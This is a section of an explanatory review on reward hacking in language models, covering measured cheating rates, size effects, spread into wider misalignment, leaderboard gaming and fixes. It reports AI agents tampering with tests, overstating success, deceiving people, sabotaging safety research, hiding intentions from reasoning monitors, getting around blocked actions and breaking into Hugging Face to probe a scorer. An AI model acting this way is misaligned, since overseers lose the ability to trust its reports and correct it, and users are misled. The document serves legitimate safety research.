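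*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found the same pattern when people supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments. The pattern did not appear when GPT-4 supplied both in a simple, consistent way, but it did when the simulated annotators varied in their preferences as people do. The paper suggests that inconsistent labels cause part of the fall by weakening the reward model. They can't be the only cause, because the gold reward also fell in Gao's experiments, where the labels were perfectly consistent.

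A gold model also leaves out the gap between human judgments and what people want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this gap on questions and programming problems with known answers. Ordinary training taught the models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding correctness directly made the answers more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training didn't reward good explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure about correct answers. If a study had treated those evaluators' approval as the true goal, the more accurate model could have appeared worse.

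## Language models that exploit their scoring

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Developers have since trained much stronger models on automatically scored tasks. In a typical task, the model writes a computer program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of tests. Many of these models work as agents, meaning they can open files, run commands and correct their own work over many steps. An agent with this access may be able to pass the tests without writing a working program, for example by changing the tests.

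### How often models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking on its tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures for a task about speeding up a model's training. With the original instructions, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, "Please do not reward hack" gave 70%, and a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended gave 95%. None of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. METR's percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. If so, the differences between prompts could easily be chance.

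A one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 model. The model hacked all 10 runs, even when the instructions told it to train a model and not to copy the reference one. When warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it hacked 3 runs out of 10. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in 1,000, but the sample is tiny and a language model decided which runs counted as hacking.

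By 2026 cheating had become common enough to make some test results hard to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and counted as cheating any run in which the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on what to do with the cheating:

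| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do.

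Other studies count different things. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) looks at apparently successful runs on long tasks. Rogero also collects figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Transluce, a research group that studied coding sessions with real users. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained small models on programming tasks whose tests the models could see.

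| Study | Model and task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6, recreating complex programs | Attempts in which the model tried to hack | About 80% |
| METR | Agents from several companies, tasks that take people over 8 hours | Apparent successes that involved cheating | At least 16% |
| Cursor, in Rogero | Claude Opus 4.8 Max, software problems from SWE-bench Pro | Successes in which the model retrieved a known solution | 63% |
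| Transluce, in Rogero | Coding agents working for real users | Sessions with severe misbehaviour, such as overstating success | Nearly 2% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, after training on visible tests | Solutions that gamed the tests | 56.9% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because they are shares of different things. Suppose an agent attempts 100 very hard tasks, solves 5 honestly and cheats successfully on 5. It has cheated in 5% of its attempts but in half of its successes. The low figure for real users also covers only severe cases, and Transluce found high rates of milder ones.

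Developers publish some evidence in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 21 come from Anthropic's recent system cards. Thirteen of those concern one model, Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that looks harder or reports more will have more incidents listed, so the count doesn't show that Mythos Preview misbehaved more than its rivals. METR separately found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and listed only the most interesting.

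### Do larger models hack less?

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied model size and reward quality separately. They used four models from one family, all able to read both images and text. Each model received an image with a question and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, which took no part in the training, judged whether each answer was reward hacking.

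The crudest reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added keywords for things visible in the image.

| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With reference answer | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
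| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but the rate of hacking under the form-only reward hardly changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. At 32 billion, 54.9% of the answers under that reward were worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Adding the reference answer reduced this to 26.4%, and the average answer became slightly better than before.

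The third reward used more information than the second but did worse at every size, because a model could collect the extra points by naming objects without using the image properly. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra information helps only if the check is reliable. They support this with a second test, in which a language model checked the visual evidence and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But that test used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker. The judge in the main experiment also came from the same family as the models it judged, so it may miss some of the same errors they do.

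Studies of programming agents disagree about whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same trend, with Claude models as the exception, while the SpecBench benchmark showed more capable models hacking less. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a more capable model needs to cheat less often on a given task but is better at finding ways to cheat. Kunvar Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark offers some support for this, since models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. If this explanation is right, the measured trend depends heavily on how hard the tasks are for the models being compared.

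### From cheating to wider misalignment

In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a model that learns to cheat at programming also gets worse in other ways. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to this kind of cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, they tested it in other situations.

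As Rogero recounts, learning to hack the programming reward drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, although the reward had not reinforced any of these. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

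Inoculation prompting, a stranger remedy, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it is now following its instructions. The usual explanation is that training then strengthens obedience to a slightly odd request, whereas without the prompt it strengthens a willingness to do forbidden things. This explanation is unconfirmed. Anthropic's researchers recommended the method only as one defence among several.

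*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found much the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to hack. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked.

The paper then tested whether a model could get the same protection without inoculation prompts if it was first trained on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief much more often after the training, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack. Either the belief it expressed had little influence on what it learned, as the title suggests, or inoculation prompts work for some other reason.

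*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until certain contexts trigger it. A model might then pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when something in a prompt resembles its training.

In a narrower case of spread, Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained only to game programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, meaning more ready to drop a correct answer when a user disagreed. However, they had trained this model to find weaknesses in a reward model while evading a detector, so the result may not apply to ordinary training. Anthropic's experiment has a similar limit, because its researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable. They showed that hacking can lead to sabotage, but did not establish how often it does so without this setup.

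### Benchmarks as targets for developers

Developers also have reasons to raise their models' scores, since customers and investors read public leaderboards. One of the best known, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

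Publishing only the highest of 27 scores would inflate the result even if all 27 versions were equally good, because of the optimizer's curse. If chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a non-causal cobra effect, as when the agency reports each applicant's best of ten attempts.

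Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on Arena-like questions by up to 112%. Such training is harder to call gaming, because a model trained on what Arena users ask may become more useful to people who ask similar things. The higher score misleads only those who take it as a measure of general ability. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's account.

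Agents can now make a benchmark unreliable without any help from their developers. Cursor's finding about SWE-bench Pro means that a pass often showed only that Claude Opus 4.8 Max could look up an existing fix. Suppose a model passes 70 problems out of 100 but retrieves the solution in 63% of those cases, so that it writes only about 26 of the fixes itself. It might have solved some of the other 44 unaided, so its score without looking up solutions would be between 26 and 70. Cursor's figure is itself based on a language model's judgments of 731 runs.

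A developer who publishes the 70 may have done nothing dishonest, but has little reason to go looking for the 26.

### What the models were trying to do

Frequent hacking doesn't show that a failure is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because training can produce the same behaviour without any aim behind it.

Early in 2026, for example, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but also scored answers with such creatures higher. Training made those answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train later models. The habit came from ordinary selection for higher scores, as did the drift in Gao's curves, and there is no sign that any model was trying to fool the reward model. The excessive refusals that Yao and colleagues measured probably also came from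 selection.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a model's aims more directly in an experiment that Rogero describes. They trained o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users and developers each preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then looked at what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training went on. This is better evidence of the model's aims than a count of hacks, because the researchers changed its assumptions about its scoring and saw its behaviour change to match.

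In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a written record of their reasons. OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark, and about 700 took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were confident that the tasks were impossible, so a correct solution was no use to them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it.

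The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so much of their effort went into defeating a stricter measure than the one in use.

METR's conclusion depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of what influenced them. The investigators also had so much text to read that they delegated much of it to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, the agents repeated the same aim over several days and acted on it, so this is about as clear a case of adversarial Goodhart as anyone has documented.

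| Case | Evidence about intent | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's goblins | None | Ordinary selection by training |
| Yao and colleagues | None, since the judge assessed only the answers | Ordinary selection by training |
| Beigi and colleagues, code gaming | A classifier labelled the solutions, not the reasons for them | Unclear |
| METR's 2025 prompts | Hacking continued after explicit requests not to | Probably adversarial |
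| o3 and the grader | Behaviour followed what the model believed the grader wanted | Adversarial |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Deliberate steps to uncover hidden tests and expected answers | Adversarial |
| Hugging Face | Stated reasons, and days of work consistent with them | Adversarial |

Even explicit reasoning may not show whether a model intended to break the rules. Thaman found a written rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, but the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that misunderstands what the task allows may plan a hack carefully without that intention.

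The models in these cases also seem to have aimed only at getting the score. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents took egregious steps to gain long-term power.

Training on a flawed score rewards any behavior that raises the score, and a model can reliably raise it by using information about how the scoring works. Ordinary selection during training can therefore produce a model that behaves as an adversary afterwards.

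### Fixable bugs or a structural problem

Developers can identify and remove the cause of many individual hacks. A better reward cut hacking by more than a third in Yao's 2-billion-parameter model. Rogero finds general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces hacking.

Beigi and colleagues got a large improvement without rewriting the tests. They trained an "auditor" to estimate, from the reward model's internal activity, the probability that an answer is genuine. During training, an answer's reward shrinks as that probability falls. On the programming tasks, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

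| Training method | Solutions that gamed the tests | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an ensemble of reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| With the auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Gaming rose about fifteenfold in ordinary training, but the model also became better at programming, so a high gaming rate doesn't mean that training achieved nothing. Adding the auditor removed most of the gaming and gave the best programming results. The gaming rate with the auditor was still 18.4%, nearly five times the rate before training. Beigi and colleagues also kept the auditor fixed while they trained the final model, and a stronger model might learn to evade it.

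Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more than a collection of bugs. They call their explanation the "proxy compression hypothesis". A reward turns many things people care about into one number, so different behaviours, such as a valid argument and a convincing fake, get the same score. Training pushes the model toward whichever is easier to produce, and repeated rounds can leave the model and its evaluator with the same blind spots. Yao and colleagues likewise cite a proof by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang that hacking is an equilibrium of training under limited evaluation, and suggest that larger models shift this equilibrium without removing it.

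Compression can't be the whole explanation. A program that checks mathematical proofs also reduces a long argument to pass or fail, yet every proof it passes is valid. Exploitation depends on whether behaviours with the same score are equally good, which varies a great deal between tasks. The structural argument is also little help in predicting how often hacking occurs. Like the theorem that almost any imperfect reward is hackable, it is compatible with a hacking rate of 60% or of one in a million.

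How models behave after developers try to fix an exploit is better evidence for the structural view. When developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the actions that agents had used to find solutions online, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. When OpenAI researchers added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward, the monitor became another proxy to satisfy, and models could learn to write reasoning that hid their intentions while they continued to hack.

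METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, and the cheating was visible enough for people to find and report. METR said it might be more worried about a later model that showed much less cheating, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.
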